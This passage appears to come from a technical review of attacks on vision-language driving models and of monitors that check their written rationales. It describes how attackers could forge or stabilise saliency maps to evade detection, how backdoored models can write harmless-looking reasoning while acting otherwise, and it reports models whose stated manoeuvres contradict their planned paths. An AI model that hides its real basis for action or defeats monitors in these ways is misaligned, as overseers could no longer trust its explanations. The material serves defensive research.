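The attack in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, comes closer to what the attacker at the billboard needs. It makes vision transformers misclassify an image and corrupts the attention map at the same time. Zheng, Li and Liu report that the new map is coherent and appears to justify the wrong answer. They prepared the images on one transformer, CaiT-S, and tested them on other models they had no access to. The attack succeeded on 79.4 per cent of images for ViT-B, more than 81.5 per cent for DeiT-B and TNT-S, and 49.7 per cent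 for ResNet-50. These rates don't measure how often a false map fooled anyone, and at least the ResNet-50 figure must describe wrong predictions alone, because ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and has no attention map of this kind.

Both results come from models that label still images or match them with text, and none of them plans a driving path. Both attacks relied on faint pixel changes, which the attacker at the billboard cannot make, and a printed patch would have to control both the planned path and the saliency map. The weakness could still carry over, because many driving models also use a vision transformer as their encoder. Premise 4 is in doubt for such models, but these studies did not test it on any of them.

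Someone who trains the model can manipulate its saliency maps more easily than someone who can only change images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a dishonest developer can manipulate gradient-based explanations arbitrarily. Real photographs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images, and a model's behaviour on that slice does not determine its gradients in directions that lead out of it. Suppose that x₂ is always 0 in real data. The models f = x₁ and f = x₁ + 5x₂ then have identical outputs on every real input, but a gradient map ranks x₁ highest for the first model and x₂ highest for the second. A supplier who had planted a backdoor could in principle make the model's maps look reassuring in the same way, and tests on recorded driving would not reveal the change.

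### Making maps harder to move

The simplest defence is smoothing. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. In the two-input example, averaging over random noise in x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduces the slope with respect to x₂ from 2 to 0.27 at x₂ = 0. At x₂ = 0.0157, the average slope is close to 0. x₁ ranks first in the smoothed map at both points, so the small change in x₂ no longer reverses the order.

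SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a version that needs only one such pass. It smooths the kinks in the network's internal functions, but only while computing the map. Both versions recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could still change the maps, but much less than without it.

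Smoothing also makes a saliency map less faithful. The version that needs less computation explains a smoothed copy of the network, not the network that plans the path. SmoothGrad explains the network's average behaviour around a frame. In the two-input example, that average is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but an attack may depend on the sharp local behaviour that averaging removes.

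A developer can instead train the model itself to have lower curvature. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, argue that this is not enough, because people look mainly at the few highest-scoring regions. In one of their examples, a manipulated map was closer to the original by the usual distance measure than another one was, yet it kept only 36 per cent of the top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92 per cent. Whether two regions swap places depends on the gap between their scores as well as on the curvature. If Iᵢ and Iⱼ are the scores of two regions, Hᵢ and Hⱼ describe how quickly those scores change with the image, and ε limits the attacker's change, then

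average gap ≥ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) − (ε/2)‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

If the lorry scores 0.50 and the billboard 0.49, even slight curvature could move the billboard above the lorry. With scores of 0.50 and 0.10, reversing the order would take much more curvature. The training method that Chen and colleagues propose therefore both widens the gaps between scores and lowers the curvature. It takes far less computation than adversarial training, which computes a new attack on each image at every step, but the developer still has to retrain the model.

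The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to the bound above, which concerns the average gap over neighbouring images. The order of the regions could still be reversed in some of those images, and an attacker would look for them. A certificate for each frame would be a stronger guarantee, because it would establish that no change below a given size can push the lorry out of the top-ranked regions.

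Complete success would also make attacks harder to detect. Suppose a map of the car's planned speed were guaranteed to keep its top regions under any pixel change of up to 8 steps. An attack within that bound could still change the speed while the map went on highlighting the lorry, so Premise 1 would fail by design. The guarantee would protect an engineer from a forged map, but it would remove the signal a detector needs.

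Such a bound does not cover a printed patch, which can change the pixels in its area by far more than 8 steps. A stabilised map could still shift towards an attacked billboard, but the bound would not stop the attacker from shifting the map somewhere else.

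## Whether the trajectory depends on the rationale

An engineer who suspects the billboard can erase it from the recorded images and run the model again. The engineer can test a rationale in a similar way, by changing the sentence and checking whether the path changes. If the car slows for the stated reason (premise 3), then replacing "slow down for the stopped lorry" with "keep speed, the lane is clear" should make it slow less. Researchers have run such tests on several driving models with no attacker involved. In most cases, the meaning of the text had only a small effect on the path, and sometimes it had no visible effect.

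### Editing the model's own words

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its rationale, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version with the same images and motion history. Two of the five edits removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision. One used a language model to rewrite it, for example by turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, one negated it with a fixed template, and one replaced it with a decision sentence from a different scene.

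A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also measured how far the path moved after a harmless paraphrase, and subtracted that distance. For an edit T in scene s, the effect is

Δ(s) = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_paraphrase, a_self)

where a_self is the path planned from the model's own text, a_T is the path planned from the edited text, and D is the average displacement error between two paths. To give these distances a scale, they also blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved.

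For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.639 metres further than a paraphrase did, about 19 per cent of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved it. This was the largest effect of any change in meaning. The table gives all the effects on the same scale, calculated from the published distances. DriveLM is a set of 799 test scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV is a set of 349 driving events recorded by NVIDIA.

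| Model and test set | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

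These percentages are not shares of the decision. Blank cameras are an unusual input, and a model may still plan a reasonable path from its motion history, which would shorten the scale and raise the percentages.

Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of only 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. A model that fully followed an edit from "keep speed" to "stop" would move it by about 33 metres, because a car at 30 km/h travels 50 metres in six seconds but stops after about 17 if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The comparison is rough, because some edits changed only the direction and would have moved the path less even if the model had followed them fully. The average could mean that the model shifted its path slightly in every scene, or that it followed the edit fully in about one scene in sixteen and ignored it in the rest. In the second case,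 the rationale would cause a few manoeuvres, but an engineer could not tell which ones.

The trajectories of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it had a different meaning. Averaged over both models, removing the text's content had about 16 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, and changing the decision it stated had about 3 per cent. For ORION, changing the stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Manalu and colleagues conclude that these two models depend mainly on the presence or form of the text.

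Part of this difference may come from the design of the test. AutoVLA learned to plan after either a full rationale or a fixed phrase that replaces it, so a blank or filler text is unfamiliar and could change its path for that reason alone. When editing the decision, the researchers also changed only the block that explains the action in AutoVLA, and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION. If the original recommendation stayed in place, ORION may have followed it. The Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and the researchers edited all of it.

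Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Deleting its rationale affected the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three kinds of false decision changed the path. The model usually seems able to plan from the images and motion history alone, yet a false sentence can still change the path. A patch that corrupted the rationale could therefore affect the path both through the rationale and directly through the image.

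Any test that inserts false text into the rationale may underestimate how much the rationale normally contributes to the trajectory. The false text contradicts what the cameras show, and a well-designed model should not accelerate towards a stopped lorry because its rationale describes the lane as clear. Such a model might override false text even if it uses accurate text. The deletion test avoids this problem because it introduces nothing false, and for Alpamayo-1.5 it suggests that the normal contribution is small. However much the rationale contributes, a model that can override it has another basis for its decision, which the rationale may not mention.

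### Removing the object that the rationale names

In another test, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image, along with its shadows and reflections. Five people rated a sample of the edited images at 4.6 out of 5 on average for realism and quality of removal. The models then wrote a new rationale and planned a new path. The researchers prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

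The new rationales stopped citing the removed object in every case tested. This is encouraging because it shows that what the models write about an object depends on seeing it, so they are not just reciting stock reasons. The planned paths did not always change with the rationales. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left of its lane. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same.

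These cases show that the text and the path can disagree, but the paper does not report how often this happens. An unchanged path is not always a fault, because the scene may have contained a second reason to keep right, such as a narrowing road. Even then, the new sentence about nudging left would be wrong, since it describes a manoeuvre that is not in the path.

Like the patch experiments, this result supports premise 1. It supports premise 3 less strongly, because an accurate list of visible objects does not explain why the car moved.

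### Stated direction and driven direction

A simpler comparison requires no edits. Manalu and colleagues selected ordinary scenes in which a model had generated text announcing a move to the left or right, then checked whether the planned path ended to the left or right of the line the car started on.

| Model and test set | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
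| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The 54 per cent false alarm rate for Alpamayo-1.5 is based on this comparison, so it matters whether the measure is fair.

When a car turns at a junction, it ends up many metres to one side, so the sign of the sideways distance shows which way it went. A nudge is much smaller, and the shape of the road can hide it. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane for 50 metres ends up 50² / (2 × 500), or 2.5 metres, to the left of its original heading. If it also nudges half a metre to the right to give a parked truck more room, it ends up 2 metres to the left. The car would have moved as the model's rationale described, but this test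 would count it as a contradiction.

NVIDIA's labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1* define a nudge as moving away from the centre of the lane. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), monitoring is difficult because the reasoning often refers to the scene, while the path consists of raw coordinates. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) measures sideways behaviour partly by displacement relative to the lane, which would be a fairer way to judge nudges. A nudge can also be over before the path ends. In six seconds at 50 km/h, a car covers about 83 metres, enough to move around a parked truck and return to the middle of the lane.

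Bends alone probably do not explain the whole result. If the Alpamayo models always followed their stated nudges, and bends in both directions were equally common, the paths labelled "left" should end further left on average than those labelled "right", by about 1 metre if each nudge were half a metre. The measured gap between the median endpoints was 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. Nudges that end early could make the gap this small, and so could chance in samples of this size. The result therefore casts doubt on the Alpamayo models' statements about direction, but 54 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts itself.

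AutoVLA's score may also depend partly on the kind of manoeuvre. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of its left and right paths were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests mostly turns rather than small adjustments. On the same NVIDIA events, its rationales included a direction about half as often as Alpamayo-1.5's, perhaps because they seldom include small adjustments.

The high agreement between AutoVLA's rationale and its path may arise because both follow the driving instruction the model receives, so it does not show that the text steers the car. If the instruction is to turn left, AutoVLA can write about turning left and plan a left turn without either output depending on the other. The editing test supports this explanation, since negating the decision in the rationale hardly changed the path. AutoVLA's rationale therefore predicts the car's direction well but does little to explain why the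 car takes it. Alpamayo-1.5's rationale has more influence on its path, but in this test it did not predict which side the path would end on.

### Contradictory rationales and causal questions

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a stronger negative result for Alpamayo-1.5. They used one recorded scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced the model's rationale with five others in turn. One said that a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, and another that the light was red and the car must brake immediately. The other three called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. A model that acted on its rationale should have produced five clearly different paths, but Alpamayo-1.5 produced almost the same path every time.

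They repeated the test with the images hidden, the motion history hidden, and both hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's five paths still coincided. A second driving model, OpenREAD, also ignored the false rationales as long as it had the images. Its paths separated slightly when the images were hidden and clearly when the motion history was hidden too. OpenREAD can evidently use the text but hardly does so when it has better information, which fits the idea that a model may override false text.

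This seems to conflict with the KAIST result, in which false decisions had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras on the same Alpamayo-1.5. Differences in study design probably explain most of the conflict. Chembu and colleagues compared paths on plots of a single scene, while Manalu and colleagues averaged measured distances over hundreds of events and repeated the runs with three random seeds. If Alpamayo-1.5 follows false text in only a minority of scenes, a single scene will usually show no effect. If its path changes slightly in every scene, a shift of half a metre is easy to miss on a plot that covers tens of metres. The single scene was also an open junction with a green light, approached by a car that was already accelerating, so the other inputs all favoured driving on. The source of the scene may matter too, because Manalu and colleagues chose NVIDIA's recordings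 to match the Alpamayo models' normal input format.

These differences do not fully explain why the paths coincided even when the rationale was the only informative input left. The replacement text may never have properly reached the action decoder, which reads the language model's stored internal state rather than the words themselves. Manalu and colleagues checked their procedure by reinserting each model's unedited text in the same way. *CausalDriveBench* reports no such check for its masking experiment. Until someone repeats that experiment on more scenes with measured distances, the KAIST figures are the better estimate for Alpamayo-1.5.

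The main part of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can identify what causes a car's behaviour. Its 7,285 questions, based on recorded city driving, distinguish objects that affect the car now from those that could soon affect it and those that are merely visible. For example, a green light might cause the car to proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car on the shoulder would not matter. A language model drafted the underlying cause-and-effect diagrams, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of them. A later audit of 365 questions found errors in under 1 per cent.

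Cosmos-Reason-2, a VLM that does not specialise in driving, scored highest of the 13 models, with 70.6 per cent of its answers correct. Guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent and was one of four models below chance. ORION scored 57.3 per cent, but two language models acting as judges gave its reasoning only 0.19 out of 2, so a correct answer often did not mean that the reasoning was good.

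A score below chance on mostly yes/no questions usually means that a model favours one answer or handles the format poorly. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained to write one sentence about its own next manoeuvre, so a quiz about hypothetical events may underestimate its understanding of a scene. Still, the scores make it harder to assume that a fluent rationale reflects such understanding.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that language and planning are separate in current models. But the correlation compares different models, so it cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its written reasoning. A model might follow its reasoning closely or ignore it, whether it plans well or badly.

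Their tests with altered instructions bear more directly on that question. They told each model to suppose that something in the scene was different, such as the colour of a traffic light, and compared the new path with a reference path for the altered scene. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7 per cent of tests, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 34 per cent. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path suitably in 48.7 per cent. As with the injected rationales, the images still showed the original scene, so keeping the same path might sometimes be sensible.

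### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning and fine-tuned their own VLMs on different parts of it to find out what planning depends on. Besides images, the full version gave the model the car's speed, recent positions and navigation goal as text. The table shows planning scores out of 100 over three seconds for versions of one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

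| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, images, motion and navigation data | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without a rationale | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Rationale and images only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version with neither images nor a rationale did as well as the full model. From these results, Song and colleagues hypothesized that the path comes mainly from the motion and navigation data, and that the written reasoning is a by-product of training that does not cause the plan. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

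Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model's path depends on the rationale it has just written. Song and colleagues do report one test of this dependence, perhaps added in a later revision. When they replaced the decision in the finished model's rationale with an incompatible one from another scene, the model's open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene lowered it to 92.36. These scores measure the quality of the plan, not how far individual paths moved, but a model that followed the false decisions would surely have lost more than 0.17 points.

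In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the motion history, so a car that had drifted left appeared to have drifted right. The planned manoeuvre also switched sides, but in every sample they inspected by hand, the rationale still supported the original direction.

The same study illustrates why attention weights are a poor measure of influence. While generating the path, the model gave 17 to 21 per cent of its attention to its own reasoning, depending on the layer. In the final layer, it gave 19 per cent to the reasoning and 27 per cent to the motion and navigation data. Yet replacing the decision in that reasoning changed almost nothing, while removing the motion and navigation data ruined the plan.

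The hypothesis is well supported for the models that Song and colleagues trained, but it may apply less strongly to others. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so speed and recent positions predict its path well except in emergencies. A driving model that never used its cameras would be immune to the billboard but useless behind the stopped lorry. In the KAIST study, blanking the cameras moved the released models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so those models do use their images.

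NVIDIA's results also suggest that reasoning has some value for planning. *Alpamayo-R1* compares two small models that both received route information, one trained on rationales and paths and the other on paths alone. The model trained on rationales had a 4.8 per cent lower error over six seconds, measured on the best of six sampled paths. On difficult scenes, the reduction was about 13 per cent over six seconds and 8 per cent over three. In closed-loop tests on 75 scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. A benefit this size could be hard to see in a three-second test made up mostly of ordinary driving.

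Even if training on rationales improves driving, the rationale a model writes on the road may not determine its path. Learning to name the important objects could improve the model's internal representation of the scene, which the planner might then use without relying on the written rationale. This would fit Alpamayo-1.5's response to deletion and would help explain why changes to the rationale and trajectory were only weakly correlated in ReasonBreak.

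Researchers have found similar problems in general language models. Manalu and colleagues review this work and describe two kinds of test. One alters the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The other alters a cue in the question and checks whether the reasoning reflects it, and they place *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) in this second group. They also cite two 2026 papers that give reasons for caution about the results. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and Young finds that measured faithfulness depends on the method used to measure it. The same caution applies to driving, because a one-sentence rationale has to leave out most of what influenced the path. A rationale that omits the billboard is therefore incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

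### Training for agreement

Developers know that a model's rationale and its path can be inconsistent. *Alpamayo-R1* lists this mismatch among the weaknesses of a model trained only to imitate examples, and describes a further stage of reinforcement learning to correct it. The model produces several rationales and paths for the same scene, and training favours those whose reward is above the group's average.

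Part of the reward is for consistency between the rationale and the planned path. A program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", then works out the intended behaviour from the rationale and compares the two using fixed rules. This part of the reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A rationale that the program cannot interpret also gets 0, so the model cannot gain by writing something vague enough to fit any path.

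NVIDIA tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Another AI model graded the rationales from 0 to 5 by comparing them with reference texts. A close encounter means the car came too near another road user.

| Training | Grade for the rationale | Agreement with the path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good rationales | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
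| Plus rewards for good rationales and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for good rationales, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging a driving model by how well it explains itself. Rewarding only good rationales made them much more convincing to the grader but less consistent with what the car did. A developer who looked only at the text would have seen an improvement.

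Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 and reduced the path error. This is an improvement, because a car that announces a stop at a junction and then stops is safer and easier to supervise. The evidence that the rationale became more faithful is weaker. The researchers measured agreement with the same rules they had used for the reward, so the model could have learned to satisfy those rules without becoming more consistent in other ways. The model would also earn the full reward if it chose a manoeuvre internally and then produced a matching sentence and path.

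The KAIST study offers an indirect check. Manalu and colleagues report that the two Alpamayo models they tested differ only in this later training, which Alpamayo-1.5 had received and their copy of Alpamayo-R1 had not. Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to all three kinds of false decision, and Alpamayo-R1 to only one. This suggests that the later training made the words influence the path more strongly. But the share of paths that ended on the stated side did not rise with the training, at 49 per cent for Alpamayo-R1 and 46 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5.

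The endpoint measure is crude and may not detect an improvement. Another possible reason is that the model produces paths in two ways. NVIDIA says that reinforcement learning uses trajectory tokens, which the language model generates itself, while a separate action decoder produces the path the car follows. Some of the agreement learned with the tokens might not carry over to the decoder.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several other attempts to connect words and actions more closely. SimLingo trains its planner to follow language instructions using simulated alternative futures. CF-VLA re-evaluates its intended action before planning the path. DriveMA generates a short action label first and receives a reward when the path matches it. According to *Commit2Drive*, such methods encourage consistency but do not guarantee it. Guarantees come mainly from rule-based systems outside the model.

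Training a model's reasoning to agree with its path may also worsen its understanding of the scene. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on the CausalDriveBench questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its starting point. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its own starting point. Chembu and colleagues suggest that the consistency reward discourages any reasoning that does not fit a typical path, including correct reasoning about unusual events. This remains a hypothesis because they compared three driving models with different training and did not retrain any of them with a different reward. If it is right, developers could end up with a model that understands unusual scenes, such as a lorry stopped on a motorway, less well even though its stated reasoning matches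 its path more often.

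## Checking the rationale against the trajectory and the scene

A rationale can help expose an attack even if it isn't the real reason for the car's path. It makes a claim, such as "slow down for the stopped lorry", and software can compare that claim with something else. If the two conflict, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor could make three such comparisons:

- The trajectory check compares the manoeuvre announced in the rationale with the planned path.
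- The scene check compares the rationale with an account of the road from another source. This could be a second model, a map, traffic rules or lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.
- The history check compares the rationale with what the model wrote a moment earlier.

The table applies them to the four possible outcomes of the billboard attack.

| Outcome behind the lorry | Trajectory check | Scene check | History check |
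|---|---|---|---|
| The text reports a clear lane, and the car drives on | No alarm, because text and path agree | Alarm, if the other source shows the lorry | Alarm, if the model reported the lorry earlier |
| The text announces slowing for the lorry, and the car drives on | Alarm | No alarm, because the text is true | No alarm, because the text stays the same |
| The heat map highlights the billboard, and the car drives on | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Possible alarm, if the monitor also compares heat maps |
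| Text and heat map look normal, and the car brakes too gently | No alarm, because "slow down" fits the path | No alarm | No alarm |

### Alarms without an attack

A simple trajectory check has a false alarm rate of 54 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5 (84 of 155 scenes) and 7 per cent for AutoVLA (15 of 202), calculated from the direction counts of Manalu and colleagues. On the same recordings as Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA's rate was 11 per cent.

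The false alarm rate limits how much an alarm can reveal. If the check has recall r and false alarm rate f, then

odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before × r / f

Since r cannot exceed 1, an alarm can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 1/f, which is 1.8 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 13.5 for AutoVLA. If an attacker interfered with one in 10,000 announced turns and nudges, and every attack produced a contradiction, there would be about 5,400 false alarms for each real one with Alpamayo-1.5 and 740 with AutoVLA.

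Real attacks would not always produce a contradiction. If an attack made the direction of the path unrelated to the text, the two would conflict about half the time. For AutoVLA, a contradiction would still multiply the odds of an attack by 6.7. For Alpamayo-1.5, the factor would be 0.92, because contradictions would be slightly less common under attack than in normal driving. Inconsistency can therefore signal an attack only if the model is consistent in normal driving.

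AutoVLA's low rate does not guarantee that the check would work on that model. A patch that changed the text and the path together would cause no alarm. The check also has nothing to compare when the rationale states no direction, as in about three quarters of AutoVLA's 799 DriveLM scenes. The attack behind the lorry concerns braking, so a check on direction alone would miss it.

*Drive the Thoughts* tests a fuller trajectory check that covers both speed and direction. The researchers collected 150 rationales with their trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5, without any attacks, in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Annotators first judged whether each rationale was accurate about the scene, safe to follow and logically coherent. Of the 100 rationales that passed, 26 had a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

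The researchers then tested monitors meant to find these contradictions automatically. The simplest monitor matched the text against about 200 known phrases. The others asked a language model to score the agreement between text and path from 1 to 5. Some versions gave it only the path's waypoints and speeds, and others added the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map. The table shows the results for two of the four language models tested.

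| Monitor | Alarms per 100 unattacked pairs | Alarms that annotators confirmed as contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 22 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, waypoints only | 50 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lane position | 39 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, waypoints only | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 25 | 21 |

Lane position helped mainly on bends. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road bent to the right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The endpoint measure behind the 54 per cent figure would therefore have counted this scene against the model.

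A better consistency check cannot remove the contradictions that the model itself produces, so even a perfect one would have flagged 26 of the 100 pairs. As signs of an attack, all 25 alarms in the best result are false, including the 21 that the annotators confirmed as contradictions. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate of contradictions on ordinary roads could be quite different.

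Whatever their cause, the alarms may still help find dangerous plans. Annotators rated 7 of the 26 contradictory paths as unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones.

The trajectory check is best suited to attacks that change only the action and leave the text normal, as a backdoor might. *Drive the Thoughts* cites work by Severi and colleagues in which poisoned language models acted on a backdoor while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Severi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the reasoning with the final response. If a driving backdoor behaved the same way, the trajectory check could detect it even if the trigger were unknown, provided that the model's reasoning rarely contradicted its trajectory otherwise.

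### Second opinions about the scene

The scene check also raises alarms when there is no attack, because driving models sometimes describe the road wrongly. In the *Drive the Thoughts* sample, 43 of the 150 rationales made a claim that the camera images did not support. One called for keeping distance from a vehicle directly ahead in the car's lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane. A perfect scene check would therefore have flagged 29 per cent of these unattacked pairs. Including the 26 contradictions among the reliable rationales, perfect scene and trajectory checks would together have flagged at least 69 of the 150 pairs, or 46 per cent.

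The best evidence for second opinions comes from simpler tasks, in which a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection*, built a detector called ViLAS for systems that read traffic signs. A small VLM looks at the same picture as the sign classifier and measures how well it matches the name of each possible sign. Both models produce a probability for every sign, and ViLAS calculates how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

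α = ½ [D(p_S ‖ p_G) + D(p_G ‖ p_S)]

Here p_G comes from the classifier, p_S comes from the VLM, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. ViLAS raises an alarm if α exceeds a threshold set on clean images. As an invented example with only two possible signs, suppose the classifier gives a 90 per cent probability to an 85 mph limit and 10 per cent to a 35 mph limit. If the VLM gives them 80 and 20 per cent, α is about 0.04. If it gives them 10 and 90 per cent, α is about 1.76.

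Mumcu and Yilmaz tested ViLAS on photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, using four attacks on four classifiers. Its average AUC was 0.94, where 0.5 means guessing, compared with 0.75 for a method based on removing noise from the image. For adversarial patches, ViLAS scored between 0.84 and 0.94. The test used only clean images that the classifier had read correctly and attacked images that had fooled it. On a real road, the classifier would also misread some dirty or half-hidden signs, and each of those errors could cause a false alarm.

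*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Shield, which applies a stricter rule. A CLIP model compares the image with short descriptions such as "Picture of a parrot" and picks the best match. If its choice differs from the classifier's, the system gives no answer. Villani and colleagues tested this on thirteen classifiers and six collections of photographs, and report that it rejected adversarial images that would have evaded the classifiers' own defences. They also tested attackers who knew about the CLIP model and so had to make both models produce the same wrong label.

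Both systems would need changes for driving. Two rationales for the same scene can both be correct but mention different things, such as a lorry in one and a cyclist in the other, so a monitor would have to distinguish a difference in emphasis from a real conflict. Declining to answer is also harder for a car than for a photo classifier, because a car travelling at 85 km/h still needs a path.

Traffic rules can also provide an independent check. In *WIP*, a 2025 work-in-progress presentation, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues asked language models to find implausible signs in AutoSec-X, a set of 40 driving scenarios based on the US manual for traffic signs. One scenario puts a stop sign beside a highway where the car is travelling at 65 mph. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, classified 37 of the 40 scenarios correctly (92.5 per cent). Two other models scored 82.5 per cent, and the weakest,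 a small version of Llama, scored 55 per cent.

The small Llama model's explanations were closer in meaning to the reference explanations than those of either of the two models that scored 82.5 per cent, so a convincing explanation again did not reliably indicate accuracy.

The language models in this test received each scenario as structured text that already listed the road type, speed and signs. The test therefore shows that they know many traffic rules, but not whether a camera-based system would supply the right facts under attack. A rule check might have caught the altered speed sign if 85 mph was implausible for that road. It would not help in the lorry case, because an empty lane doesn't violate any traffic rule.

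The response-profile detector from Vashagh and Razavi-Far also measures how well an image matches text descriptions, but it uses the same CLIP model that the attacker is trying to fool, so it does not provide an independent check. The detector looks for traces of the attack in CLIP's responses and does not need CLIP to describe the scene correctly.

The detector's AUC on two other photograph datasets was similar to its AUC on CIFAR-10. It ranged from 90 to almost 100 per cent in ordinary tests, and averaged 84 per cent on one of the datasets against attackers who took the detector into account. In one ordinary test, the detector caught 93 per cent of attacked images with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, which would mean a false alarm about every two seconds on a ten-frame-per-second camera. It takes about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not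 test it on driving scenes.

### When the second source shares the error

A second source helps only if the attack doesn't mislead it in the same way. If a fraction q of successful attacks give the second source the same false picture of the road, the scene check can catch at most a fraction 1 − q of successful attacks. If q is 0.8, the check would miss at least four in five, however well the software compared the two accounts.

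Mumcu and Yilmaz tested this by giving the sign classifier and the VLM's image encoder the same architecture, ResNet50. The AUC for PGD, which makes faint changes to every pixel, fell to 0.13, compared with 0.98 or 0.99 when the classifier had a clearly different design. An AUC of 0.13 means that attacked images usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones, presumably because both models confidently misidentified the sign in the same way.

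For patches, by contrast, the AUC with the shared architecture was 0.84, the same as the lowest score with a different classifier. This may be because the patches in this test contained pictures of other traffic signs, which could confuse models of different designs about equally. Choosing a different encoder may therefore protect better against pixel noise than against something printed on a billboard.

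Tests on driving models give reason for similar caution. In the transfer study by Fernandez and colleagues, most patches designed for one model also worked on the others. Dolphins and LeapVAD, which the researchers group together because both use CLIP-based encoders, were especially vulnerable to each other's patches. OmniDrive uses a different encoder, but its average vulnerability to patches made for other models was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 for Dolphins.

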